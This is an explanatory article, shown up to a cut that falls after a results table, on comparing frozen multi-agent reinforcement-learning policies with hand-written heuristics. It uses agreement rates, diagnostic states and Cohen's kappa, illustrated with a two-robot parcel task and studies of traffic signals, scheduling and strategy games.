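# Comparing learned multi-agent policies with hand-written heuristics

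## What is being compared, and why

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number that scores the result. Over many thousands or millions of steps, it learns to act in ways that earn high scores. Engineers have trained controllers for traffic signals, warehouse robots and fluid flows this way. The trained controller is usually a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose numbers a reader can't interpret. One way to find out what it does is to compare its choices with those of simple rules that people already understand, such as "go to the nearest target" or "give green to the longest queue". If the choices mostly match, the rule can serve as a description of the controller. This practice has no agreed name or standard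 procedure.

### From rewards to a policy

A state is the situation at one moment, described by a set of features. In each state the agent chooses an action, lands in a new state and receives a reward. A policy maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as learning a policy that maximizes the expected return. Many systems give later rewards less weight, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

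*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, uses the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or go home and recharge, and its reward is the number of cans it collects. Searching yields more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and a robot that runs flat needs a rescue, which lowers its reward. A fixed policy for this robot has two lines, one for each battery level, so anyone can read it.

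In most problems, a learned policy has so many values that a person could read them all and still not know the strategy. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, simulate a ring of 64 patches on which 448 "cooperators" produce a resource that they and 192 "defectors" consume. Each agent decides whether to stay, step left or step right. It sorts what it sees into one of 729 categories and keeps a private table with a value for every category and action, which makes 2,187 entries per agent and about 1.4 million for the population. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (2026), bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, which have more than 16,000 connections between those two layers alone.

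A learned policy here means a policy trained with reinforcement learning and then frozen, so that it does not change during the comparison.

### What changes with several agents

Each agent in a team has its own policy, and together these policies make up the joint policy. An agent seldom sees the full state, so it acts on an observation, the part of the state that reaches it. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) gives traffic lights as an example. A junction may lack suitable sensors or have only coarse ones, and its controller does not fully see what the controllers at other junctions are doing. Two different situations can then look identical to an agent, and it has to respond to both in the same way unless it remembers earlier observations.

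The agents may also act at the same time. In Zhang and Zhao's simulation, agents that decide at the same step all see the arrangement as it was before any of them moved, and then move together. Two robots can therefore set out for the same parcel and not find out until after they have moved.

Each agent's partners are also part of its environment. A robot's gain from going left depends on where its partner goes, so the gain keeps changing while the partner is learning. Freezing the policies stops these changes, but the gain still depends on the partner. Zhang and Zhao show how strong this dependence can be. They measured how tightly cooperators cluster, using an index that is near 1 when agents are scattered at random. In two tests that differed only in the cooperators, they replaced randomly moving defectors with the same trained defectors, whose tables were identical in both tests. This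 lowered the index from 11.0 to 7.9 when the cooperators had learned alongside defectors that were also learning, but raised it from 24.7 to 45.6 when the cooperators had learned among randomly moving defectors.

*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes a common hybrid approach in which the algorithm uses information about the whole team during training, but each agent afterwards acts only on its own observations. Agents can therefore coordinate closely without exchanging messages, which makes the joint policy harder to infer from watching one of them.

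### Heuristics, and why there are so many good ones

A heuristic, or rule, is a hand-written policy whose logic a person can state in a few lines. Like a learned policy, it maps observations to actions, so we can compare the two case by case.

Many control problems, such as timing traffic lights and dispatching trucks, had hand-written rules long before reinforcement learning, and the rules that worked stayed in use. Other rules come from watching people, including the one bin Kamruddin and colleagues use for a video-game task in which players drive virtual cattle into a circle by approaching them from behind. Under this rule, the herder starts with the animal closest in angle, measured from the centre of the circle, and after penning it moves to the next closest. When two animals are within 20 degrees of each other, the herder fetches the farther one first and collects the nearer one on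 the way. In an earlier study with one player and three animals, the rule correctly predicted the order in which people picked their targets in about 79 per cent of trials. The version for two herders also favours animals that are close to the herder and far from the partner.

A more basic reason is that only a few quantities matter in many tasks. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had AI systems write short control programs for 13 problems in fluid dynamics and compared them with the best available learned policies. The programs matched or outperformed the learned policies on 10 of them. One program, for waves in a falling film of liquid, measures the shape of the wave upstream, waits eleven time steps while the wave travels, and then acts. This shows that a difficult control problem can have a solution short enough to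 read, but the result does not carry over directly to hand-written rules for teams, because software wrote these programs and each task had a single controller.

Bin Kamruddin and colleagues describe hand-written rules as simplified approximations of human decisions, with little flexibility when a task becomes more complex or unfamiliar. Deriving the rules can also take long study of how people do the job.

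### Two robots and their parcels

The running example is a small invented task in which two robots collect parcels on a grid. At each step, both robots act simultaneously, and each either moves one cell up, down, left or right or stays in place. A robot picks up a parcel by reaching its cell. Both robots see the whole grid, including each other. The team earns 1 point for each parcel and loses 0.1 points for every step until the last parcel is picked up, with no discounting.

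Two obvious rules are Nearest and Split. Nearest sends each robot to its closest parcel. Split assigns the robots different parcels to minimize the total distance. When only one parcel remains, Split sends the closer robot to fetch it while the other waits.

In a single row of twelve cells, robot A starts in cell 1 and robot B in cell 8, with parcels in cells 7 and 12. Under Nearest, both robots head for cell 7. Robot B gets there first, at step one, then turns round and reaches cell 12 at step six, so robot A collects nothing. Under Split, sending A to cell 7 and B to cell 12 requires 6 + 4 = 10 cells of travel, while the reverse requires 11 + 1 = 12. Robot B therefore leaves the parcel next to it and reaches cell 12 at step four, and A reaches cell 7 at step six.

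Both rules finish in six steps and earn 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points, but robot B first moves in opposite directions under the two rules. If robot A starts in cell 5 instead, Split needs only four steps and earns 1.6 points, while Nearest still needs six. Robot A moves right first in all these cases, so an observer who watched only robot A's first move could not tell the rules apart.

Suppose a pair of robots has learned this task by reinforcement learning and does it well. Which rule, if either, describes what they do? They might follow Split, follow Nearest and succeed because the layouts are favourable, or do something that neither rule captures, such as each staying in its own half of the grid.

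### Scores and behaviour

Papers on learned controllers often compare two things together: which policy scores higher and whether the two policies act alike. If two joint policies choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every state they can reach, they must have the same expected return. But policies with equal returns may still act differently, because the return is a single number that many different behaviours can produce.

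Zhang and Zhao ran two baselines, one with every agent standing still and one with every agent moving at random, and total welfare came to 2,199 in both. Welfare here is the benefit agents draw from the resource, minus a fixed cost of production and a cost of crowding that grows when agents gather in the same places. Both baselines leave the agents scattered evenly round the ring, so benefit and crowding are nearly the same. The score depends on how the agents are spread out, and hardly at all on whether they move.

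Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that runs of one algorithm on one task from different random starts can also have similar returns but behave differently, and that they then differ in robustness and in how they fail. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some of the robot-arm policies for putting a peg into a hole learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to failure on real hardware, because it needs precise timing and an accurate gripper. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) found that policies for treating sepsis had similar estimated value across random starts but varied in their use of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. All of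 these examples involve a single agent.

A score leaves out more about a team than about a single agent, because a shared reward does not show how much each agent contributed. In the first parcel layout, robot B does all the work under Nearest and half of it under Split, but the return is the same. For the same reason, Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* that team returns need to be supplemented with other measures. Some algorithms had learned almost nothing in a simulated warehouse, and earlier researchers had attributed this to rare rewards. Khlifi and colleagues counted how often each agent used each action and found that the successful policies relied heavily on one action, which the failing algorithms had perhaps never learned to exploit.

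Scores can also differ when the behaviour is of the same kind. Zhang and Zhao's cooperators learned to move towards richer patches, and the researchers also tested three hand-designed rules that do the same. The rules scored between 1,105 and 1,378, against 1,742 for the learned policies, mainly because the rules crowded the agents together even more. The learned policies followed a milder form of the same strategy, though someone who saw only the totals might think they followed a different one.

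Garnier and colleagues compared scores and actions separately on a task in which jets reduce the drag on a cylinder. After comparing scores, they gave the same 400 observations to their readable program and to two policies trained with the standard algorithms PPO and SAC. The PPO policy's actions were closer to the program's than the SAC policy's were. Yet when the task ran for 400 steps instead of the usual 80, the PPO policy lost stability, while the SAC policy and the program remained stable. Garnier and colleagues suggest that the PPO policy and the program differ mainly outside the conditions of successful control, and on long runs such differences could matter a great deal.

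Someone choosing a controller for a traffic junction will mostly want the scores. But learning what an existing controller does requires comparing behaviour, because the margin by which the neural network beats the old rule doesn't show how the network behaves.

### What kind of explanation this is

Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, distinguishes policies that are readable by design, such as a list of rules, from post-hoc explanations, produced after training. Some methods work on only one type of network, while others are "model-agnostic", meaning that they treat the agent as a black box and work from its observed behaviour or from a simpler model that approximates it. Comparison with heuristics is post-hoc and model-agnostic. It requires a frozen policy, a set of states and a record of the policy's actions in them, so it works equally well on a table, a network or a commercial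 controller whose workings are secret.

Poupart and colleagues favour inspecting the inside of the networks in multi-agent systems. The tools they recommend include saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that mattered most to an output, and circuit analysis, which traces a computation through the network's components. These tools may reveal how a network arrives at a choice. Comparing actions cannot do this, because two networks that act alike get the same description even if they work differently. However, Poupart and colleagues concede that inspection can produce illusions and that there are no known correct explanations to check its results against. It is easier to check an action, such as whether a robot turned left.

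A more closely related method is to fit a surrogate model, often a decision tree, to imitate a network's choices. Fitting always produces some tree, whereas a hand-written rule is written before anyone has looked at the network and can fail to match it. A match with a hand-written rule is therefore more informative. The drawback is that the network may follow a strategy that nobody has written down.

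*Improved Reinforcement Learning Pushing Policies via Heuristic Rules* (2021) contains an early example of the method, with a single robot that pushes objects. The researchers ran each learned policy for 200 episodes and, in every scene, measured the angle between its push and the push a heuristic would have made. They used two heuristics, one local and one global, and concluded that plain reinforcement learning had produced a policy closer to the local one.

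For the parcel robots, the equivalent is to place the trained pair in positions such as the row of twelve cells and record whether each robot makes the move that Nearest or Split would make. The agreement rate is the share of positions in which the moves match. A separate replacement test is needed to find out whether the team would do as well with the rule running in place of the network.

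## Choosing the rules, the inputs and the states

Before computing an agreement rate, a researcher has to decide which rules to test, what information each policy receives and which states to compare them in. A bad decision on any of these can make an unrelated rule look like a good description of the learned policy, or hide a real resemblance.

### Which rules to test

Most candidate rules come from a field's literature. In factory scheduling, "dispatching rules" determine which job a free machine takes next. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) compares a learned scheduler with 14 of these rules, including one that favours jobs with the shortest processing sequence.

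The best-known adaptive rule for traffic signals is MaxPressure. It chooses between phases, which are sets of movements through a junction that get a green light together. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?*, give each phase the score

Σ max(0, upstream queue − downstream queue),

summed over the movements it serves, and MaxPressure picks the phase with the highest score. They also test a simpler rule, Greedy-queue, which picks the phase with the most waiting vehicles. Suppose one phase serves 12 waiting cars whose exit road already holds a queue of 10, and another serves 5 cars with a clear road ahead. Greedy-queue picks the first phase. MaxPressure scores them 2 and 5 and picks the second.

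Comparing a learned policy with a single heuristic is rarely enough. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) cites a simulation of 44 dispatching rules in which none was best on every criterion, so there is no obvious rule for a good scheduler to resemble. Success rates don't settle which heuristic to compare against either. In *Improved Reinforcement Learning Pushing Policies via Heuristic Rules*, the global heuristic for the pushing robot considers the empty space on the whole table, while the local one considers only a quarter of the table, around the target object. The global heuristic succeeded in 97.9 per cent of scenes and the local one in 98.8 per cent, yet they could choose very different pushes in the same scene. The learned policy was closer to the local heuristic, so a test with the global one alone would have missed most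 of the resemblance.

The set should also include a random policy, because some matches happen by chance. The parcel robots have five actions, so a policy that picks uniformly at random matches any other policy in a fifth of states on average. With two actions, it matches in half. A policy that always takes the same action is also useful, since many controllers favour one action. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) compared two networks that had separately learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They chose the same action in 51.38 per cent of 10,000 states. Always guessing each network's more common action was right 51.32 per cent of the time on its own runs, so the agreement is not evidence that the networks shared a strategy.

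*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024) compares a learned team's decisions with those of the best heuristic, and the comparison has the same problem. The two almost never agreed at the four points where material enters the system. At three of four other points, the learned policies essentially imitated the heuristic. But the heuristic made the same decision every time at those three points, so a rule that always sends material to the same place would match equally well. The agreement therefore doesn't support the rest of the heuristic's logic.

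### When the right rule is missing

A comparison can rank only the rules it includes, and the best of them may still be wrong. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a single junction with four phases. MaxPressure chose the same phase as a learned controller in 81 per cent of logged decisions, against the 25 per cent expected from random choices. Xie and colleagues also used a language model to search for new rules, and found one that matched in 93 per cent. Without that rule in the comparison, MaxPressure would look like the explanation. The new rule also favours phases with high pressure, but it gives extra weight to the worst single direction, adds a small bonus for the phase that is already green and adjusts each phase's score by a fixed amount.

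The comparison somewhat favours the new rule, because the researchers tuned those fixed amounts on the same logged decisions they used to measure the match. But average travel time was also 21 per cent longer under MaxPressure than under the learned controller, which is another sign that MaxPressure was missing something.

This can go badly wrong with the parcel robots. Suppose the learned pair follows a third rule, Halves. Each robot collects the nearest parcel in its own half of the row and waits if there is none. In the earlier layout, with the robots in cells 1 and 8 and the parcels in cells 7 and 12, both parcels are in B's half, so B collects them in six steps while A waits.

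A researcher who has thought only of Nearest and Split would compare those two rules with these 12 moves, six for each robot. Nearest matches all of B's moves but none of A's, because it would send A to the right every time. Split gets both robots' first moves wrong but matches the other 10, because once B has picked up the first parcel, only one is left, and Split also makes A wait while B fetches it. Split therefore seems to describe the pair well, even though the robots never share out the parcels.

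A learned controller can also resemble a heuristic because of how engineers designed it. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes many systems that use pressure to guide reinforcement learning. In one hybrid, MaxPressure sets the order of the phases and the learned part only adjusts how long they last. This hybrid would always agree with MaxPressure on the next phase, so only the durations could show what it had learned. The controller that Xie and colleagues studied takes pressures as inputs, so it isn't surprising that pressure-based rules describe it fairly well.

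Researchers can add rules after watching the learned policy, and often should. They need to test those rules on new runs, because a rule written to fit a few recorded runs may also fit details that occurred in them only by chance.

### Giving both policies the same information

An agent with a limited view may be unable to follow a rule that depends on the state of the whole system. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) point out in *RAIL* that a network imitating a better-informed one can't fully match it if the better-informed network acts differently in states that look identical to the imitator. The same argument applies when the better-informed policy is a hand-written rule.

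Suppose each parcel robot could see only three cells in either direction. From cell 8, robot B would see the parcel in cell 7, but not robot A in cell 1 or a parcel in cell 12. Split sends B to the right if there is a parcel in cell 12 and to the left if there isn't. Both layouts look the same to B, so if they are equally common, no policy without memory can match Split's move for B in more than half of these states.

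The researcher can calculate the maximum possible agreement rate from the log. The researcher groups the states that look the same to the agent and counts how often the rule gives its most common action in each group. The sum of these counts, divided by the total number of states, is the highest rate that any memoryless policy with the agent's view could achieve. An agreement rate of 60 per cent is close to the highest possible if the maximum is 65 per cent, but not if it is 100 per cent.

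If a rule uses information the agent can't see, the comparison is unfair, and the agreement rate may not distinguish a systematic search from aimless wandering. In an example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), an agent stands on a line with a goal at one end, but can see only the cells near it. One sensible strategy is to walk right until the end comes into view and turn back if the goal isn't there. An agent trained to imitate a policy that knows where the goal is will step left or right with equal probability until it gets close to an end. If the goal is equally likely to be at either end, then until an end first comes into view, both agents match the rule "go to the goal" half the time on average.

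When a rule needs information the agent can't see, the usual remedy is to rewrite it to use only what the agent sees, such as "go to the nearest visible parcel". If the agent still departs from the rule, missing information can't be the reason. It is less of a problem when the rule uses less information than the agent. Greedy-queue ignores most of what a typical learned traffic controller observes, but this is part of the hypothesis, because the rule can describe the controller well only if the other inputs seldom change its decisions.

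The form of the inputs also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial decision models, which choose from a list of options without any training on the task. With one model, the mean waiting time at a junction was about 297 seconds when the model received readings lane by lane, and under 4 seconds when it received a summary organized by phase. These models are not learned policies in the sense used here, but input form matters for learned policies too. A frozen network should receive its inputs in exactly the form used in training, and the rule's inputs should come from the same record.

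### Rules with memory

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a traffic rule might hold each green for 20 seconds and then move to the next phase. To apply it, we need to know how long the current phase has been green, which depends on what the learned controller has done.

Suppose both policies make a decision every 5 seconds, and the learned controller switches from phase 1 to phase 2 after 10 seconds. At 15 seconds, phase 2 has been green for only 5 seconds, so the rule would keep phase 2. If the rule's timer had instead kept running as though its own earlier choices had taken effect, it would show 15 seconds of phase 1, and the rule would keep phase 1. Its choice would then differ from the controller's because it was based on a traffic situation that never occurred. Resetting the timer at every logged state would cause a different error, because the rule would never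 switch.

The log is enough to update a rule's memory of events, such as which phase was green, but may not be enough to update a memory of intentions. A rule such as "choose a parcel and keep going until someone picks it up" has to store a target, and the robot's movements may not reveal which parcel that is. The researcher has to decide how to set the target, for example by keeping the rule's last choice until that parcel disappears, and should report that decision. A learned policy with its own memory must receive the observations of a run in order, from the beginning.

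### Putting actions in the same form

The Nearest rule selects a parcel, while the parcel robots' network outputs a movement, so comparing them requires translating one output into the other. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) describes the same difficulty in transferring what an agent has learned to a task with different actions. The transfer requires a mapping between the two sets of actions, and therefore knowledge of how they correspond.

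Turning a target into a movement is usually easier than inferring a target from a movement, because a step to the right may be a step towards several parcels. However, several movements may be correct for the same target. If the nearest parcel is three cells up and two to the right, moving up and moving right both bring the robot closer. Requiring "up" would count a harmless difference in route as a disagreement. Accepting either move is fairer, but it raises a random policy's chance of a match from one in five to two in five, so the random baseline has to use the same scoring.

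Different choices can lead to the same action. The controller in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) chooses weights for a composite pressure score, which determines the phase. Different weights can produce the same phase, so its training method groups them by phase. A comparison should likewise be based on phases, not weights. When every available set of weights gives the same phase, the decision can't distinguish one way of choosing weights from another. Diagnostic states are meant to avoid this problem.

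Safety limits can also make two policies seem to agree. Zhang and colleagues' signals must stay green for between 5 and 50 seconds, and separate software enforces these limits on most of the controllers. If the log contains only the phases that ran, it will show the same action for both policies whenever the software overrides them both. It is better to record each policy's choice before the limits apply, or to leave out the moments when only one action is possible.

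The number of available actions also affects how closely rules match a learned policy. Xie and colleagues fitted readable rules to a learned controller that only decides whether to keep the current phase or switch to the next. Rules with the same two options matched the controller in 84 per cent of decisions on average, but rules that could choose any phase matched it in only 48 per cent. Agreement rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that allow different actions.

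With continuous actions, researchers may compare only part of the action. The work on the pushing robot measured only the difference in push direction, so its result doesn't cover how far each policy pushed.

### Recording the states

The basic procedure for comparing a rule with a learned policy is:

1. Freeze the learned policy and start a run.
2. At each step, save the full state, what each agent observes and which actions are possible.
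3. Save the action that the learned policy chooses.
4. Work out the rule's action in the same state and save it, but do not carry it out.
5. Carry out the learned policy's action, update the rule's memory if it has one, and go to the next step.
6. Repeat from many starting positions.

The fourth step matters because if the rule's action took effect even occasionally, the run would move into states that the learned policy might never reach by itself. Running the two policies separately and comparing their decisions at matching times doesn't work, because after the first different decision they face different situations, and any later difference may simply reflect that.

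A policy that outputs probabilities can act by drawing an action at random or by always taking the most likely one, and the log should record actions chosen by the same method the controller uses in operation. Liu found that the choice can matter a great deal in a task where an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Liu extracted simple rules from the networks' recorded actions and combined them into one policy. This policy averaged −443 when the rules came from randomly drawn actions and −142 when they came from the most likely ones, where −500 means failing every time.

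### Whose runs supply the states

The procedure above takes its states from the learned policy's own runs, so it shows how well the rule describes what the policy does in normal use, which is usually what people want to know.

Researchers can also run the rule and record what the learned policy would have done. This shows whether the policy would act like the rule in situations the rule creates. An engineer replacing a traffic rule with a network might care about this, because the network will start with the queues the rule left behind.

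The two answers can be very different. On the run described earlier, in which the learned pair follows Halves, Split matches 10 of 12 moves. When Split moves the robots from the same starting position, only 2 of its 12 moves match what the learned pair would have done in each state. Split walks A towards cell 7, but Halves would keep A still at every step, so A's moves never match. Halves would first turn B back towards cell 7. The two rules then give B the same move for two steps as it nears cell 12, after which Halves would send B back for the other parcel while Split makes it wait.

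Mixing states from both sets of runs covers the situations that either policy would meet. This suits a comparison in which neither policy is the standard for judging the other, but the result depends on the share of states taken from each set. In the parcel example, an equal mixture gives 12 matches out of 24, which differs from the match rate in either run alone.

Liu's two pole-balancing networks show why it helps to report agreement separately for each network's states. Liu took 5,000 states from each network's runs. On the second network's states, the first network chose one action 4,994 times, while the second divided its choices almost evenly between the two actions. On the first network's states, the second network chose the opposite action every time, while the first divided its choices almost evenly. The agreement rates of 52.2 and 50.6 per cent therefore mostly reflect how often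 one network happened to choose the action that the other chose always or almost always. The pooled rate of 51.38 per cent does not show that, on each set of states, one network hardly varied its action.

A rule that closely matches the learned policy on that policy's own runs may also reach different states when it takes control. Xie and colleagues' fitted rules, which used the keep-or-switch format, matched the controller in 84 per cent of its decisions, but travel times were about 18 per cent longer on average when the rules ran the signals. The researchers attribute this to accumulated switching errors. In a team, the states also depend on which partners are present, which matters in replacement tests.

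### Repeated states

Runs often begin alike, so a log can contain many copies of a few opening states. Suppose 100 runs of the parcel task all pass through the same three states and then through seven states each that never recur. The log has 1,000 entries, 300 of them copies of the three opening states. If a rule matches the learned policy in all three openings and in 60 per cent of the later states, the agreement rate is 72 per cent. Counting each distinct state once gives 423 matches in 703 states, or 60 per cent. The first rate is 12 points higher because it includes each of the three easy opening decisions 100 times.

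Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, dealt with this problem in an early check of action agreement. They compared learned policies with each other, not with hand-written rules, to make sure that a set of test opponents was varied. They ran every combination of policies for 30 episodes, pooled the states the agents observed, removed duplicates and calculated how often each pair of policies preferred the same action.

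| Game | States collected | After removing duplicates | Share left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gathering-Small | 2,160,000 | 170,966 | 8% |
| Gathering-Open | 4,860,000 | 585,963 | 12% |
| Leduc Poker | 4,483 | 282 | 6% |

In the two Gathering games, agents compete for apples on a grid. Leduc Poker is a small version of poker played with six cards. In every game, more than 85 per cent of the entries were repeats, so if they had all been counted, a few common situations could have determined the result.

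Removing duplicates, however, changes what the agreement figure measures. With the full log, it measures how often two policies agree in use, and with duplicates removed, it measures how many different situations they agree in. If a traffic controller meets the same light evening traffic thousands of times, counting that state once would understate how much its behaviour there matters. Reporting both figures avoids having to choose. Two entries are duplicates only if they match in everything that either policy uses, including memory. Otherwise the researcher may merge states in which the rule gives different outputs.

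Some more recent work keeps duplicates. Xie and colleagues, for example, count every logged decision. In tasks with continuous measurements, such as the angle of a pole, exact repeats are rare anyway, but consecutive states can be so similar that they provide little new evidence. Liu therefore also calculated an agreement rate that balances the episodes, so that long ones do not dominate, and got 51.36 per cent. To estimate the uncertainty, Liu resampled by episode instead of treating every state as independent. The resulting 95 per cent interval, 50.48 to 52.26 per cent, includes the 51.32 per cent that comes from guessing each network's more common action.

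## Measuring how often two policies act alike

Once the rules are chosen and the runs recorded, each state in the log has two actions beside it, one from the learned policy and one from the rule. The simplest summary is the agreement rate. For N logged states s₁, …, s_N, a learned policy π and a rule h, it is

A(π, h) = (1/N) Σ m(sᵢ),

where m(s) is 1 if π and h choose the same action in state s, and 0 if they don't. Every logged state has the same weight, so a disastrous disagreement counts no more than a harmless one.

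### Diagnostic states

Suppose the log of the two parcel robots holds 1,000 decisions, counting each robot's move as one decision. Nearest and Split give the same action in 900 of them.

| | Rules coincide | Rules differ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned policy matches both rules | 880 | – |
| Matches Split only | – | 70 |
| Matches Nearest only | – | 20 |
| Matches neither | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

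The learned policy agrees with Split on (880 + 70)/1,000 = 95 per cent of decisions and with Nearest on (880 + 20)/1,000 = 90 per cent. Both rates are high and close together, but 900 of the decisions can't favour either rule because the two rules coincide on them. The other 100 are diagnostic states, in which the rules choose differently. On these, the learned policy matches Split 70 per cent of the time and Nearest 20 per cent.

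The overall rates hide this difference for a simple reason. Let d be the share of diagnostic states, c the match rate where the rules coincide, and b the match rate of one rule on the diagnostic states. That rule's overall agreement is then (1 − d)c + db. The first term is the same for both rules, so subtracting one rate from the other leaves

A(π, Split) − A(π, Nearest) = d(b_Split − b_Nearest) = 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.05.

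The gap between a policy's overall rates of agreement with two rules cannot exceed the share of diagnostic states, where the rules choose different actions. If Split and Nearest differed in only 1 per cent of decisions, a policy that followed Split in all of those would agree with Split only one percentage point more often than with Nearest.

Diagnostic states may be scarce. With 100 independent states, a match rate of 70 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 61 to 79 per cent, and the interval is wider if many of the states come from the same few runs. A researcher can collect more by placing the robots in suitable positions, such as the row of twelve cells in which robot B's first move depends on the rule. The resulting match rate describes those positions rather than ordinary use, so it can supplement the overall rate but not replace it.

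Diagnostic states also distinguish only between the rules being compared. In the earlier run where the learned pair follows Halves, Nearest and Split differ in 6 of the 12 moves. The robots match Split in 5 of these 6, because robot A waits while B collects the second parcel. Split therefore appears to be the much better match, although the robots are following Halves. With three or more candidates, each pair of rules has its own diagnostic states, so adding Halves would bring in the moves where it differs from Split and show that the robots aren't following Split.

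### A scheduler and two classical rules

Published comparisons often give only the overall rates. *TempoNet* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to decide which computing tasks a processor should run next so that as many as possible meet their deadlines. A single network makes all the decisions, even when there are several processor cores. The paper compares the network with two classical rules. Earliest Deadline First (EDF) runs the task due soonest, and Shortest Remaining Processing Time (SRPT) runs the task with the least work left.

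In an example from the same work, one task needs 1 unit of time and is due at time 100, while another needs 2 units and is due at time 2.2. SRPT starts with the shorter task and finishes the urgent one at time 3, missing its deadline. EDF starts with the urgent task and meets both deadlines. However, the two rules choose the same task when the most urgent task is also the shortest.

Fu and colleagues compared the actions that the network and the two rules chose on the same record of arriving tasks, and counted how many were identical. The network matched EDF in 68 per cent of actions and SRPT in 71 per cent. They conclude that the network gives more weight to short tasks than EDF does and more weight to deadlines than SRPT does.

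The two percentages could describe very different schedulers, because Fu and colleagues do not report how often EDF and SRPT match each other. The network differs from EDF in 32 per cent of actions and from SRPT in 29 per cent, so the two rules must differ from each other in between 3 per cent (32 − 29) and 61 per cent (32 + 29) of actions. If they differ in 3 per cent, the network matched SRPT in all of those cases. If they differ in 61 per cent, it matched SRPT in about 52 per cent of those cases and EDF in about 48 per cent, which would make it a mixture of the two.

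The sequences also came from separate runs, so some of the mismatches may only be the result of earlier ones.

Other evidence in the study does support a mixture. Fu and colleagues fitted a rule that gives each task the priority

0.73/(s + 1) + 0.27/(c + 1),

where c is the work remaining and s is a category for the task's slack, the time to its deadline minus the work remaining. Running the tasks with the highest priority reproduced 91 per cent of the network's choices. The researchers searched for the weights that best matched the network, an advantage that EDF and SRPT did not have, but a gain of 20 points is hard to put down to two adjustable numbers. A chart of about 600,000 decisions is weaker evidence. It shows that the network most often picks tasks with little slack and little work left, but such tasks are both short and due soon, so EDF and SRPT would favour them too.

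### Agreement by coincidence

Two policies can also match often because both use one action most of the time. Suppose a robot can only stay put or move, and the learned policy and the rule each stay put in 90 per cent of states. If their choices were independent, both would stay put in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of states and both would move in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they would agree in 82 per cent of states by chance.

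Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare two people's classifications of the same cases, corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by coincidence, then

κ = (A − E)/(1 − E), with E = Σ p(a)q(a),

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of states in which each policy chooses action a. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the amount expected by coincidence and negative for less than that. If the two policies in the example agree in 85 per cent of states, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The full counts for 1,000 states show why it is so low.

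| | Rule stays | Rule moves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned policy stays | 825 | 75 |
| Learned policy moves | 75 | 25 |

The learned policy moves 100 times, and the rule moves in only 25 of those states. Chance alone would produce 10 such matches. The two policies agree 85 per cent of the time, even though the rule misses three quarters of the learned policy's moves. Given how often each policy moves, the agreement rate couldn't have fallen below 80 per cent.

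Kappa is 0 whenever one policy always takes the same action and the other sometimes varies, because observed and expected agreement are then equal. If both policies always take that one action, the formula becomes 0/0 and kappa is undefined. This is the right outcome for the material-handling heuristic that made the same decision every time at three points.

The correction also depends on which states are included. For the two pole-balancing networks, kappa calculated from Liu's action counts is 0.00 on either network's states separately, but 0.21 on all 10,000 together. The pooled figure is higher because both networks push one way more often on the first network's states and the other way more often on the second's, and pooling the states makes this look like agreement between the networks. It is safer to calculate kappa separately for each source of states.

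### Routine actions

Kappa corrects for how often each policy uses each action, but not for decisions that almost any sensible policy would make the same way. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, describe this problem in MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains units and attacks the opponent. Many actions in a match are workers collecting resources, so two programs can have completely different strategies and still choose the same action most of the time.

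The researchers used the same agreement rate to compare short game-playing programs with one another, rather than networks with hand-written rules. One language model explained a program in plain words, and another tried to rebuild the program from the explanation. The researchers then ran the original against ten opponents and counted how often the rebuilt program would have chosen the same action. They made the same comparison with other programs as baselines, and checked whether each program got the same result (win, draw or loss) as the original against each opponent.

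| Program compared with the original | Same action | Same result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rebuilt from the explanation | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Another program with the most similar code | 79.9% | 60.0% |
| Random other program for the same map | 73.3% | 61.5% |
| Random program for a different map | 56.4% | 47.0% |

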